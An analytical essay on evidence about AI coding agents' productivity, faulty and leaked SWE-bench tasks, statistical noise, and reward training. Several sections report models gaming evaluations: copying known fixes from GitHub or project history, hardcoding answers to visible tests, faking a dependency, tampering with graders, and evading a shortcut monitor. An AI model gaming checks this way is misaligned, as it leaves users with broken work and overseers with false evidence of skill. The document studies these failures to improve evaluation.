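Companies can study their own staff, which avoids the problem of developers being unwilling to volunteer. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, with 4,867 developers in all. Each company gave a random group early access to GitHub Copilot, and the number of completed tasks rose by 26.08%. The standard error is 10.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. According to MIT Sloan, less experienced developers gained more, and the companies designed and ran the trials while the researchers analysed the data.

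Copilot at that time was not an agent but a tool that suggested code as the developer typed. These trials are therefore better evidence that AI can raise output at ordinary companies than that today's agents raise it by any particular amount. Unlike METR, Cui and colleagues measured output in pull requests, and a developer can produce more of those by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. In METR's trials, developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI.

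*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) is a larger study of agents themselves. It followed Microsoft engineers between January 5 and April 29, 2026, as they took up Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which developers operate by typing commands in a terminal. Engineers weren't randomly assigned to use these agents, so the researchers had to estimate how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged without them. They divided engineers who never used either tool into ten groups, found the combination of groups that best matched the adopters' daily pull requests over the preceding 15 months, and projected it forward. Engineers who started in the first week of January merged 24.0% more pull requests than projected (interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

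The engineers already had Copilot inside their code editors, so this is the gain from adding a command-line agent to older AI tools. The gain also lasted, with estimates of 29.4% for February and 20.0% for March and April, a drop small enough to be due to chance. By contrast, an earlier study by He and colleagues found that the gains from Cursor in open-source projects disappeared within three months.

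The main doubt is whether the adopters would have merged more anyway. An engineer who is about to begin several months of heavy coding has a good reason to install a coding agent. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested their method by pretending that the rollout had happened in October 2025, when they should have found no effect. They estimated a change of −1.1% (−10.6% to +8.6%). This suggests that the two groups weren't already diverging in the autumn, but the adopters' workload may still have changed in January.

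The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50.1% more when they used it on at least five days. The researchers treat this result as an association because cause and effect are especially hard to separate here: a week full of coding leads to both more pull requests and more days with the agent open. The difference between tools is another reason for caution. Weeks with Copilot CLI came with a gain of 24.9%, and weeks with Claude Code with only 11.4%, although developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code. Engineers may have used the two for different work, or Copilot CLI may suit Microsoft's systems better. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced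 them. They did not measure the quality of the additional code.

### When coding is only part of the job

Pull request counts and task timings cover only the part of a job that involves code. If coding takes a share *p* of working time and becomes *s* times as fast, total working time falls by *p* × (1 − 1/*s*). For someone who spends 30% of a 40-hour week coding, doubling the speed cuts coding from 12 hours to 6. The week's work then takes 34 hours, a saving of 15%.

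| Share of time spent coding | Coding twice as fast | Five times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.5% | 12% | 15% |
| 30% | 15% | 24% | 30% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% | 50% |

A coding agent can save at most the time the developer used to spend coding, even if it finishes all the code instantly. The rest of the week goes to meetings, planning, reviewing colleagues' code and deciding what to build. Going from twice as fast to five times as fast, a large technical advance, saves the developer in the middle row only another 9% of the week.

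Now suppose the same developer codes twice as fast but still spends 12 hours a week coding. They produce 100% more code, although the agent would save them only 15% of the week if they wrote the same amount as before. Both figures describe the same speedup, and a company that wants to impress its investors will probably report the 100%.

The same calculation brings the METR and Microsoft results closer together. If tasks like those in METR's trial fill 30% of the week, saving 18% of the time on each frees about 5% of the week. Microsoft's engineers merged 24% more pull requests, which they could have done in the same coding hours by working 1.24 times as fast. If coding takes 30% of their time, that speedup is equivalent to freeing about 6% of the week. But their pull requests may have changed in size, or they may have taken hours from other work to code. The extra pull requests also give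 colleagues more to review.

The formula also wrongly assumes that people do one thing at a time. A senior engineer told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that an assignment often took five to ten prompts to clarify and several more to deal with errors, and that each round lasted 10 to 15 minutes. Clarifying alone could take from 50 minutes to two and a half hours. The engineer still found the agent useful because they could review designs or attend meetings while it ran. Timing the task might show no saving, even though the engineer got more done that day.

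### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

The most extreme figures on code volume come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic also writes that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still falls far short at choosing the goals. By that description, people remain the bottleneck for some of the most important work.

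Lines of code are a poor measure even of the coding itself. AI made developers slower in METR's 2025 trial, but counting lines instead of hours would have made them look more productive. Ten of the developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their pull requests added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with AI as without it.

The estimate that eight times as much code means about 2.8 times the output comes from Thomas Kwa, who works at METR. It holds only if the new lines are as good as the old ones, and Kwa considers reasons why they may not be:

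- The code may be longer than it needs to be. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, roughly the middle of the range from the 2025 trial, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the gain in output about 2.1-fold.
- Much of it may be code that nobody would have written by hand. AI can speed up such work more than twentyfold, but it may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code.
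- People may write more code than is useful because they enjoy working with agents.

Nate Rush, a coauthor of both METR trials, thinks these problems could be large enough to overturn the conclusion. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, useful code increases only about 2.5-fold and output about 1.6-fold. Kwa replies that most of Anthropic's code was already AI-written in late 2025, when code output per person was 2.5 times the old level, so longer code can't explain most of the later rise to eight times. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection that much of the new code may be of little use. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5-fold, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

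Anthropic's internal estimates don't settle how much time coding agents save. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic reported in April 2026. Taken literally, this would mean that AI was worth as much to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The article calls that very unlikely. Anthropic wrote in the same month that AI fell "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. Both statements can be true, because progress also depends on computing power, which doesn't increase when employees work faster. Kwa cites a rule of thumb that research goes about 1.8 times as fast when researchers do 2.8 times as much work.

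### Is Anthropic's research moving faster?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) mainly estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a rough range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, and the assessment is based on about 15 interviews and on internal data about models, computing power and staffing.

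*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. They tentatively attribute about 80% of it to AI. If so, the pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old one. But the estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

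This evidence can't show how much time agents save, because METR measured progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. If scores can rise without a matching gain for users, they can also rise twice as fast without one. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, in the spring of 2026, and was otherwise steady.

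Outsiders can't check most of the rest, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its general conclusions and describe what was missing, and it says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration, but readers can't tell how much of the work at Anthropic still waits for a person, or whether that share is shrinking.

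## How much of a score gain is left after broken tasks, leaked answers and noise are removed?

METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic depends on benchmark scores, as does nearly every claim that a new coding model is better than the last. But part of a score gain can come from faulty tests, leaked answers or chance.

### The practical ceiling

A benchmark's practical ceiling is the highest score an agent can reach by doing what the tasks describe. If 10 of 100 tasks have tests that reject every reasonable solution, the ceiling is 90%. An agent can score higher only by guessing or already knowing what the faulty tests expect.

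OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) estimates how many tasks have such faults. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting it. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. They found that 82 of these tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

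Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so the ceiling is about 83.6%, or lower if some of the other 362 tasks are also faulty. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though it earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks were faulty, which would put the ceiling at 90 to 95%.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. It failed only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI considers faulty. A Hacker News reader noticed the mismatch and asked whether the audited tasks were unrepresentative or Anthropic had got its score through "shady means".

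A score above the share of sound tasks is a warning sign, because a model that has seen the solutions passes faulty tasks easily. There are also innocent explanations. OpenAI audited tasks that o3 failed some of the time, so o3 may have passed many of the faulty ones occasionally, and a stronger model may be better at guessing what the tests expect. The reviewers may also have been too strict in judging tasks faulty.

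### Four kinds of faulty task

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but later audited it too, after the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the audit, which OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher then judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the count at 249 (34.1%). Neither count includes any broken tasks that the filter missed. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

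OpenAI found four main kinds of fault:

- Overly strict tests check details of the original fix that the request doesn't mention. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never gives that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.
- Underspecified prompts leave out something that the tests check. One SymPy pull request fixed three faults and its tests cover all three, but the benchmark task describes only one.
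- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested change, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading prompts ask for the wrong thing. One SWE-Bench Pro task shows the required text with one space at the start, while the hidden tests expect two.

Low-coverage tests raise scores, and the other three faults lower them. Our estimate of the ceiling should therefore not count tasks whose main fault is low coverage, which were 4.1% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. The tests for the remaining faulty tasks, 23.3% or 24.7% of the benchmark, may reject correct work, which puts the ceiling at 75 to 77%. The 80.3% score was already above that ceiling, and the AI vendor Morph lists a later score of 89.9% for Opus 5.5.

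Faults that raise scores are harder to notice because people rarely investigate a passing result. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which an average of 7.8% of the passing changes were wrong. Benchmarks outside the SWE-bench family have problems too. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The maintainers released the resulting repairs as version 2.1. Some Terminal-Bench tasks depend on live online services, so their difficulty can change after release.

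### Solutions in the training data

All the projects in SWE-bench Verified and their human-written fixes are public. To test how much of this material models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models for up to 15 turns per task. All three sometimes reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task. Gemini 3 Flash gave the corrected code and its line numbers from only the task's ID, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

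Remembering a project's code can help a model pass a faulty task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and concluded that the hidden tests would check for it.

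These examples show that models have seen some of the solutions, but not how many points that adds. A model may be able to recite a fix when asked but not need it to solve the task. Disguising the code measures the effect more directly. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The tests still had to fail before the repair and pass after it.

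Four models lost between 6.0 and 14.4 points on SWE-bench Verified under this disguise. Renaming lowered scores more than any other single change, and over 80% of the agents' extra steps went into exploring the project. To check whether the disguise had just made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues also applied it to tasks newer than the models. Success rates didn't fall on those tasks, although the agents needed more steps. This suggests that the lost points had come from familiarity with the old tasks. Most of the models were small or cheap, so the strongest agents may lose more or fewer points.

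An older study suggests the same. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the text of an issue and asked which file contained the bug. The highest accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside SWE-bench. Differences in how clearly the issues are written may explain some of that gap.

A model that has memorized Django's files is more useful to someone who works on Django, so this familiarity isn't cheating, but it doesn't help someone with a private codebase. Memorization exaggerates the improvement from one model to the next only if the newer model has memorized more. If familiarity adds eight points to both models' scores, the scores are too high but the difference between them is right.

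### Solutions looked up during the test

Even a model that hasn't memorized the solution may find it during the test. Developers have already fixed the bugs in these benchmarks, and the fixes are usually still on GitHub, where an agent with internet access can look them up. If the evaluators left the project's later history in the test environment, the agent can find the fix there without using the internet. Looking up the fix is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the evaluators did not intend.

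*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain), from the company behind the Cursor code editor, reports an audit of 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Opus 4.8 on its maximum effort setting. An AI auditor read the records of the attempts without being told which had passed, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all attempts, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file online and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's history.

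Jain then reran the benchmark in a sealed environment, without the old history and with internet access limited to sites for downloading software packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks (63% of the 87.1% it passed), but its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer do so. If the whole loss came from those tasks, it could solve about three-quarters of them without retrieving the fix. The share of passes in which it didn't retrieve the fix, 37%, therefore understates how many of the tasks it passed it could solve without help.

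Two groups repairing SWE-Bench Pro found something similar. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and that it still solved 237 of them when GitHub was blocked. The other 114 are 15.6% of the benchmark, close to Cursor's 14 points. The paper also describes SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair by Zheng and colleagues. When they blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes. On 731 tasks, that would be a net loss of about 23 points.

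The effect on the gap between models is easiest to see in Cursor's results for SWE-bench Multilingual, which has the same kind of task in other programming languages:

| Model and effort setting | Open | Sealed | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6, max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
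| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 91.16 − 76.33 = 14.8 points in the open setting, but by only 82.03 − 76.06 = 6.0 points in the sealed setting. The other 8.9 points, about 60% of the apparent gain, disappear when the agents can't look up the answer. The order of models can also change. GPT-5.4 is 2.7 points ahead of Opus 4.6 in the open setting and 0.9 points behind in the sealed one.

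The 60% figure applies only to this pair of models at this setting. With both on "high" effort instead of "max", the lead shrinks from 7.0 to 4.0 points, a loss of about 42%. The GPT models in the table lost less than Opus 4.8, and Jain says they show no comparable increase from older to newer versions. Jain gives no error bars. He notes that agents looked for answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

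Cursor had an interest in the result because it sells a competing model and prefers its own private benchmark, but its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro. Sealing the environment may block honest uses of the internet, such as reading documentation. That probably isn't the main cause of the drop, because sealing barely lowered Opus 4.6's score, though a newer model might make better use of documentation. Developers also look things up at work, but when they've just discovered a bug, there is no posted fix to find.

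We also can't subtract Cursor's 14 points from companies' published scores. Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, below even Cursor's sealed result. Anthropic may have blocked the leaks, or it may have used another harness or effort setting. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran its own tests with the project history hidden and GitHub blocked. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, gives 56.7% for Opus 4.6 and 51.4% for Opus 4.5, compared with the 53.4% and 51.6% Anthropic had reported. Published scores for those older models therefore don't seem to depend on looking up answers. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in OpenAI's own harness, three points below the published figure.

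### What happened when the benchmark's makers repaired it

If a quarter of the tasks reject correct solutions and many of the passing solutions are copied, repairing the benchmark could raise or lower scores. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the best models scored almost 100%.

Dan and colleagues, who include one of the original benchmark's creators, repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the suspected faults. When they rewrote an unclear request, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve it from the new text. They never changed a test to match the request, and they usually discarded a task if its tests were at fault.

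The repair changed or removed 66% of the tasks, more than twice the share that OpenAI estimated was broken. But for 223 of the repaired tasks, only the grading files changed, for example to run just the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. Another 119 had requests that left out something the tests checked. One task asked for the name of a Mac application, and agents following the instructions answered "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". Every system that tried the original version failed, and all five that tried the repaired version passed.

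Copying is also much harder in the new version. The agent can reach only the server that runs its model, and a script grades its changes in a fresh copy of the project. The fresh copy proved necessary because some agents that couldn't download a software component had made a fake one outside the code they submitted. Their solutions passed in the original environment but failed in the fresh copy.

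Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks (interval 98.4% to 99.8%), Fable 5.1 resolved 99.1%, and Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the 11 systems, resolved 87.2%. Dan and colleagues write that small differences between the leading models on this set don't reflect differences in capability. On 51 tasks they picked out as especially hard, scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even these tasks don't separate the top four systems.

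This casts doubt on one of the upgrades in Hua's study, from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, which raised the score on the original benchmark by 10.7 points. Opus 5 fails only four tasks in the repaired set, so a better model can gain little there. Most of the 10.7 points must therefore come from tasks that were faulty or unclear in the original version, unless Opus 5 ran at a lower setting in Anthropic's test. Opus 5.5 may be better at guessing what an unclear request means, which would be useful to developers. It may also have memorized or found more of the answers. The published score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

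The 99.4% score probably overstates Opus 5's ability somewhat. Dan and colleagues looked for faulty tasks by closely checking the ones that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had failed, then repaired or removed many of them. They were less likely to check a task as closely if either model had passed it by luck. The correct fixes for all the tasks were also public before the models came out, so the models may have seen them in training, and repairing the tasks can't undo that. Even so, leading models can clearly do nearly all of this work when somebody describes it properly.

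### Tests that the agent can see

Another way to deal with leaked answers is to write new tasks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programs to build, ranging from a reader for a common data format to an operating system kernel. For each program, the agent received a written specification and a set of tests that it could run as often as it liked. These tests checked one feature at a time. A second set, hidden from the agent, checked whether the features worked together as the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping separately, and the hidden tests would combine them in a single query.

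Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, so only the held-out tests still showed differences between the models. In several configurations with Claude Code, the held-out pass rate was 43 to 48 points lower than the visible one. Large gaps were much more common on large programs. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the right answers to the visible tests instead of translating source code into a form the computer can run.

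Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger models, while Cursor found that the newer Claude models lost more points when it sealed the environment. Both can be true because the answer was available in Cursor's tests, and the more capable model was better at finding it. SpecBench has no public fix to copy, so a stronger model mostly does better by building a better program.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the two pass rates reward hacking. That label is too broad, because a programmer who honestly builds each feature but fails to make them work together would have the same gap. The stored answers are clearly cheating, but many of the other failures may just be bad engineering. The distinction hardly matters to the user, since the program doesn't work either way. A benchmark that tests only separate features would miss both problems.

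### How much of a lead could be chance?

Even with perfect tasks and no leaks, a score depends on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. The published scores for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, 80.0% and 69.2% on 731 tasks, show how large this effect is. If *p* is a model's score and *n* the number of tasks, the variance of the score is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The variances of the two scores add up, so the standard error of the difference is

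√(0.800 × 0.200/731 + 0.692 × 0.308/731) ≈ 0.0226, or 2.26 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.4 points, in each direction. The 10.8-point lead therefore has an interval of 6.4 to 15.2, the range Hua gives. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a lead that large. But the 4.9-point gain from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 has an interval of about 0.1 to 9.7 by the same calculation. Cursor's sealed comparison is also uncertain. Even on 500 tasks, the number in SWE-bench Verified, a 6.0-point lead at those scores would have an interval of about 0.9 to 11.0.

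This formula often overstates the uncertainty because it treats the two models as if they had taken different tests. Both attempt the same tasks, and tasks that are hard for one are usually hard for the other. If Fable 5 solved 99 tasks that Opus 4.8 failed, and Opus 4.8 solved 20 that Fable 5 failed, the lead would still be 79 tasks, or 10.8 points, but the interval would narrow to about 8.0 to 13.6 points. Readers can calculate this only if evaluators publish which tasks each model solved, as well as the totals.

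The same model can also solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on all 642 repaired tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between runs on the same task. The three models were fairly similar, and the model would explain more of the variation if a strong one were compared with a weak one. But a single attempt per task is a noisy way to choose between similar models.

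Running times also vary, which makes scores less reliable on benchmarks that measure how much faster an agent can make a program. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran the official human solutions for 740 such tasks on four types of machine. On SWE-Perf, only 11 of the 140 solutions met the benchmark's standard for a speedup every time, typically because they changed the running time so little that ordinary fluctuations hid the effect. Two other benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency, ranked the same eight submissions differently in 9 of 28 pairwise comparisons, partly because they calculate the score differently.

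An error bar covers only chance. If a fifth of the tests are wrong, adding ten times as many tasks of the same kind shrinks the error bar but doesn't correct the error that the faulty tests introduce into the score.

### The case for the benchmarks

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, agreed on Hacker News that SWE-bench Verified was saturated at 93.9%, but wrote that models scoring below that still had room to improve. Press added that all benchmarks eventually become saturated, so the team was already building new kinds, including one in which models compete against each other.

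Press (2026) also rejects the argument that public benchmarks are invalid because models have trained on the answers. Models score about 0% when such a benchmark first appears, so they can't simply be reproducing memorized solutions. Claude 2, for example, resolved under 2% of the original SWE-bench tasks, although the fixes had been public for years. This is a good argument against the view that scores reflect only memorization. But a larger model may have memorized solutions that a smaller one did not, and OpenAI's examples show that later models have memorized some of them.

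Another commenter in the Hacker News thread argued that you can account for contamination and still trust the scores, citing Anthropic's own check. For the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a Claude model estimated how likely each solution was to have come from memory. Anthropic then removed the suspicious tasks from every model's score. At the main threshold, this excluded 8 to 15% of the tasks, and the new model's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead on SWE-bench Verified was about 13 points, so more than nine were left.

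But the check looks for copied code and comments, so it could miss a model that remembers only the name of a required parameter, as GPT-5.2 did, and writes everything else itself. Most of the 13-point lead is also above the 83.6% ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit. Both companies can be right only if a model that guesses very well can pass many of the tasks that OpenAI calls faulty.

Better evidence of a real gain comes from the 276 private tasks that Deng and colleagues made from startups' code. Nobody can look up those fixes on GitHub, and the code is much less likely to be in the training data. The best models in the original study resolved fewer than 20% of the tasks. By September 2026, according to Morph, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 resolved 51.5%. The rise is at least 31 points, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points. Faulty tests can't easily explain the rise, because they were there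 from the start, but better harnesses may have contributed.

The private scores also rose faster than the public ones. The best public score in the same standardised tests went from under 45% to 61.5%, and the gap between public and private tasks shrank from roughly 25 points to 10. If models had improved mainly by memorising public code, we would expect the gap to have grown. The improvement took about a year and several model generations, so a developer who upgrades by one version gets only part of it.

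## How can training against a reward raise scores without making a model more helpful?

Much of a coding model's skill comes from reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever behavior scores well. If the reward leaves out something users care about, a model can learn to score higher without becoming more useful, and can even become more tiresome to work with.

### One training step

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company used rewards to train Composer 2, a coding model built on an existing open model. The model attempted each task several times, each time in an isolated copy of the project. The training software then adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, according to how each attempt's reward compared with the average.

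Suppose the model tries to fix a bug eight times and six attempts pass the tests. Each pass earns 1 and each failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.75. The passing attempts are 0.25 above average, so training makes everything the model wrote in them slightly more likely. The two failures are 0.75 below average, so training makes what the model wrote in them less likely.

The reward applies to a whole attempt, so it doesn't show which steps helped. If one successful attempt took four commands and another took forty, both get the same reward, and the needless commands become more likely along with the useful ones. Training may still reduce waste that leads to failure, for example when the agent runs out of time, but a reward for passing tests doesn't discourage other waste.

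### Reward models and test-based rewards

For tasks that a computer can't grade directly, developers can train a second model to predict what people prefer. People look at two answers, *a* and *b*, and choose one. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and its training fits the scores to the recorded choices with this formula:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

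Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer answer *a*. If *a* scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of new answers without human supervision.

Coding attempts are cheaper to score because software can run the code. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team explains how it turns GitHub pull requests into training tasks, much as Jimenez and colleagues did for SWE-bench. An attempt earns the reward if it passes the tests.

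Training tasks with a test-based reward therefore have the same format as the benchmark's tasks. The model gets a written request and a whole project, has nobody to ask, and passes or fails at the end. A model trained this way has practiced the format many times, even if its training data contained none of the benchmark's own tasks.

Neither kind of reward covers everything a user notices:

| Does the reward depend on it? | Reward model | Test-based reward |
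|---|---|---|
| Readable code | If the people comparing answers read the code closely | No |
| Waiting time | Rarely, since people usually compare finished answers | Only if the attempt hits a time limit |
| Keeping to the scope of the request | If people notice the extra changes | Only if an extra change breaks a test |
| Asking when unsure | If people prefer a question to a guess | An agent that stops to ask fails the task |

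Developers can add rewards for the missing qualities, but each new reward can also have unintended effects. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, cites a study in which 36.6% of the correct programs were slow after training that rewarded only correctness, compared with 15.0% after a method that also took performance into account. The review also reports that when the reward covered only code quality, models learned to submit empty files or nothing but comments, because these contained no code to penalize.

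### Too much optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model is trained heavily to maximize an imperfect reward. Having people rate every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its "gold" scores as the true quality of each answer. They trained much smaller reward models on the large model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against one of the small ones.

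The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. The authors fitted formulas to this curve, using *d* for the distance between the optimized model's output and the original's (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). With reinforcement learning, the gold score was approximately

*d*(α − β log *d*)

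and when they simply generated many answers and kept the one with the highest reward, it was approximately

*d*(α − β*d*).

α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors offset that gain. To illustrate the second formula with invented values, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gold score is 0.8 at *d* = 1, peaks at 1.25 at *d* = 2.5, falls back to 0.8 at *d* = 4, and reaches zero at *d* = 5. The answers at *d* = 4 are no better than those at *d* = 1, though their reward is much higher.

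Simple random errors in the reward can't explain why quality falls. Suppose the reward is true quality plus unrelated noise, and the two vary equally. Choosing the answers with the highest reward then still raises quality, but only by half as much as it raises the reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise didn't fit this simple model or the optimization was exploiting systematic mistakes in the reward. Using larger reward models and training them on more comparisons both delayed the decline.

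Skipping the reward model doesn't avoid this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same type of curve fits methods that train directly on people's choices. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from the same rise and fall and examines how far developers can safely optimize with a given number of comparisons.

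The Qwen Team saw a similar effect in code when a language model graded web pages from their source code and screenshots. The model in training wrote longer and longer code, which raised its grades. After the team switched to a grader that clicked through the page in a browser, extra length no longer raised grades, and test scores improved.

Tests are harder to game than a reward model, but training against them led to the same problem. The same team trained a Qwen model on bug fixes with a test-based reward, then repeated the training with a monitor that lowered the reward for attempts that took a shortcut, such as looking up the original fix. Without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising while the share of tasks solved without shortcuts fell sharply late in training. The table compares the finished models. The total counts passes both with and without shortcuts.

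| Passes | Plain reward: total | Plain reward: no shortcut | With monitor: total | With monitor: no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |

A buyer who compared only the resolve rates would always have picked the plain model. The other model would probably have been more useful for a newly discovered bug, which has no published fix to look up.

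These figures overstate the gap in real skill. A flagged pass counts as a failure here even if the model could have solved the task without a shortcut, and Cursor's sealed reruns of Opus 4.8 showed that models often can. The monitored model was also trained to avoid setting off the monitor that graded it, so it may have learned shortcuts that the monitor missed. The team tried to prevent this by reviewing new attempts throughout training and adding any new shortcuts to the monitor's list.

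Reinforcement learning encourages a shortcut only if it raises the model's reward. In the Qwen training data, the model passed 60.0% of the time overall and 72.3% of the time when it retrieved a ready-made solution. It passed only 41.5% of the time when it tampered with the grading software, so training would tend to discourage tampering. These figures are only associations, since the model may tamper mostly on tasks it is already failing.

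Outright cheating was also rare when the tasks were clear. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents hard programming problems along with test files they could read and edit. Codex with GPT-5 stored the expected answers in its code on one of 145 clear problems. It did so on four of the nine ambiguous problems, most of which had tests that accept only one of several valid answers. Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they got better, although Gabor and colleagues warn that the cheating may just have moved to harder problems than theirs.

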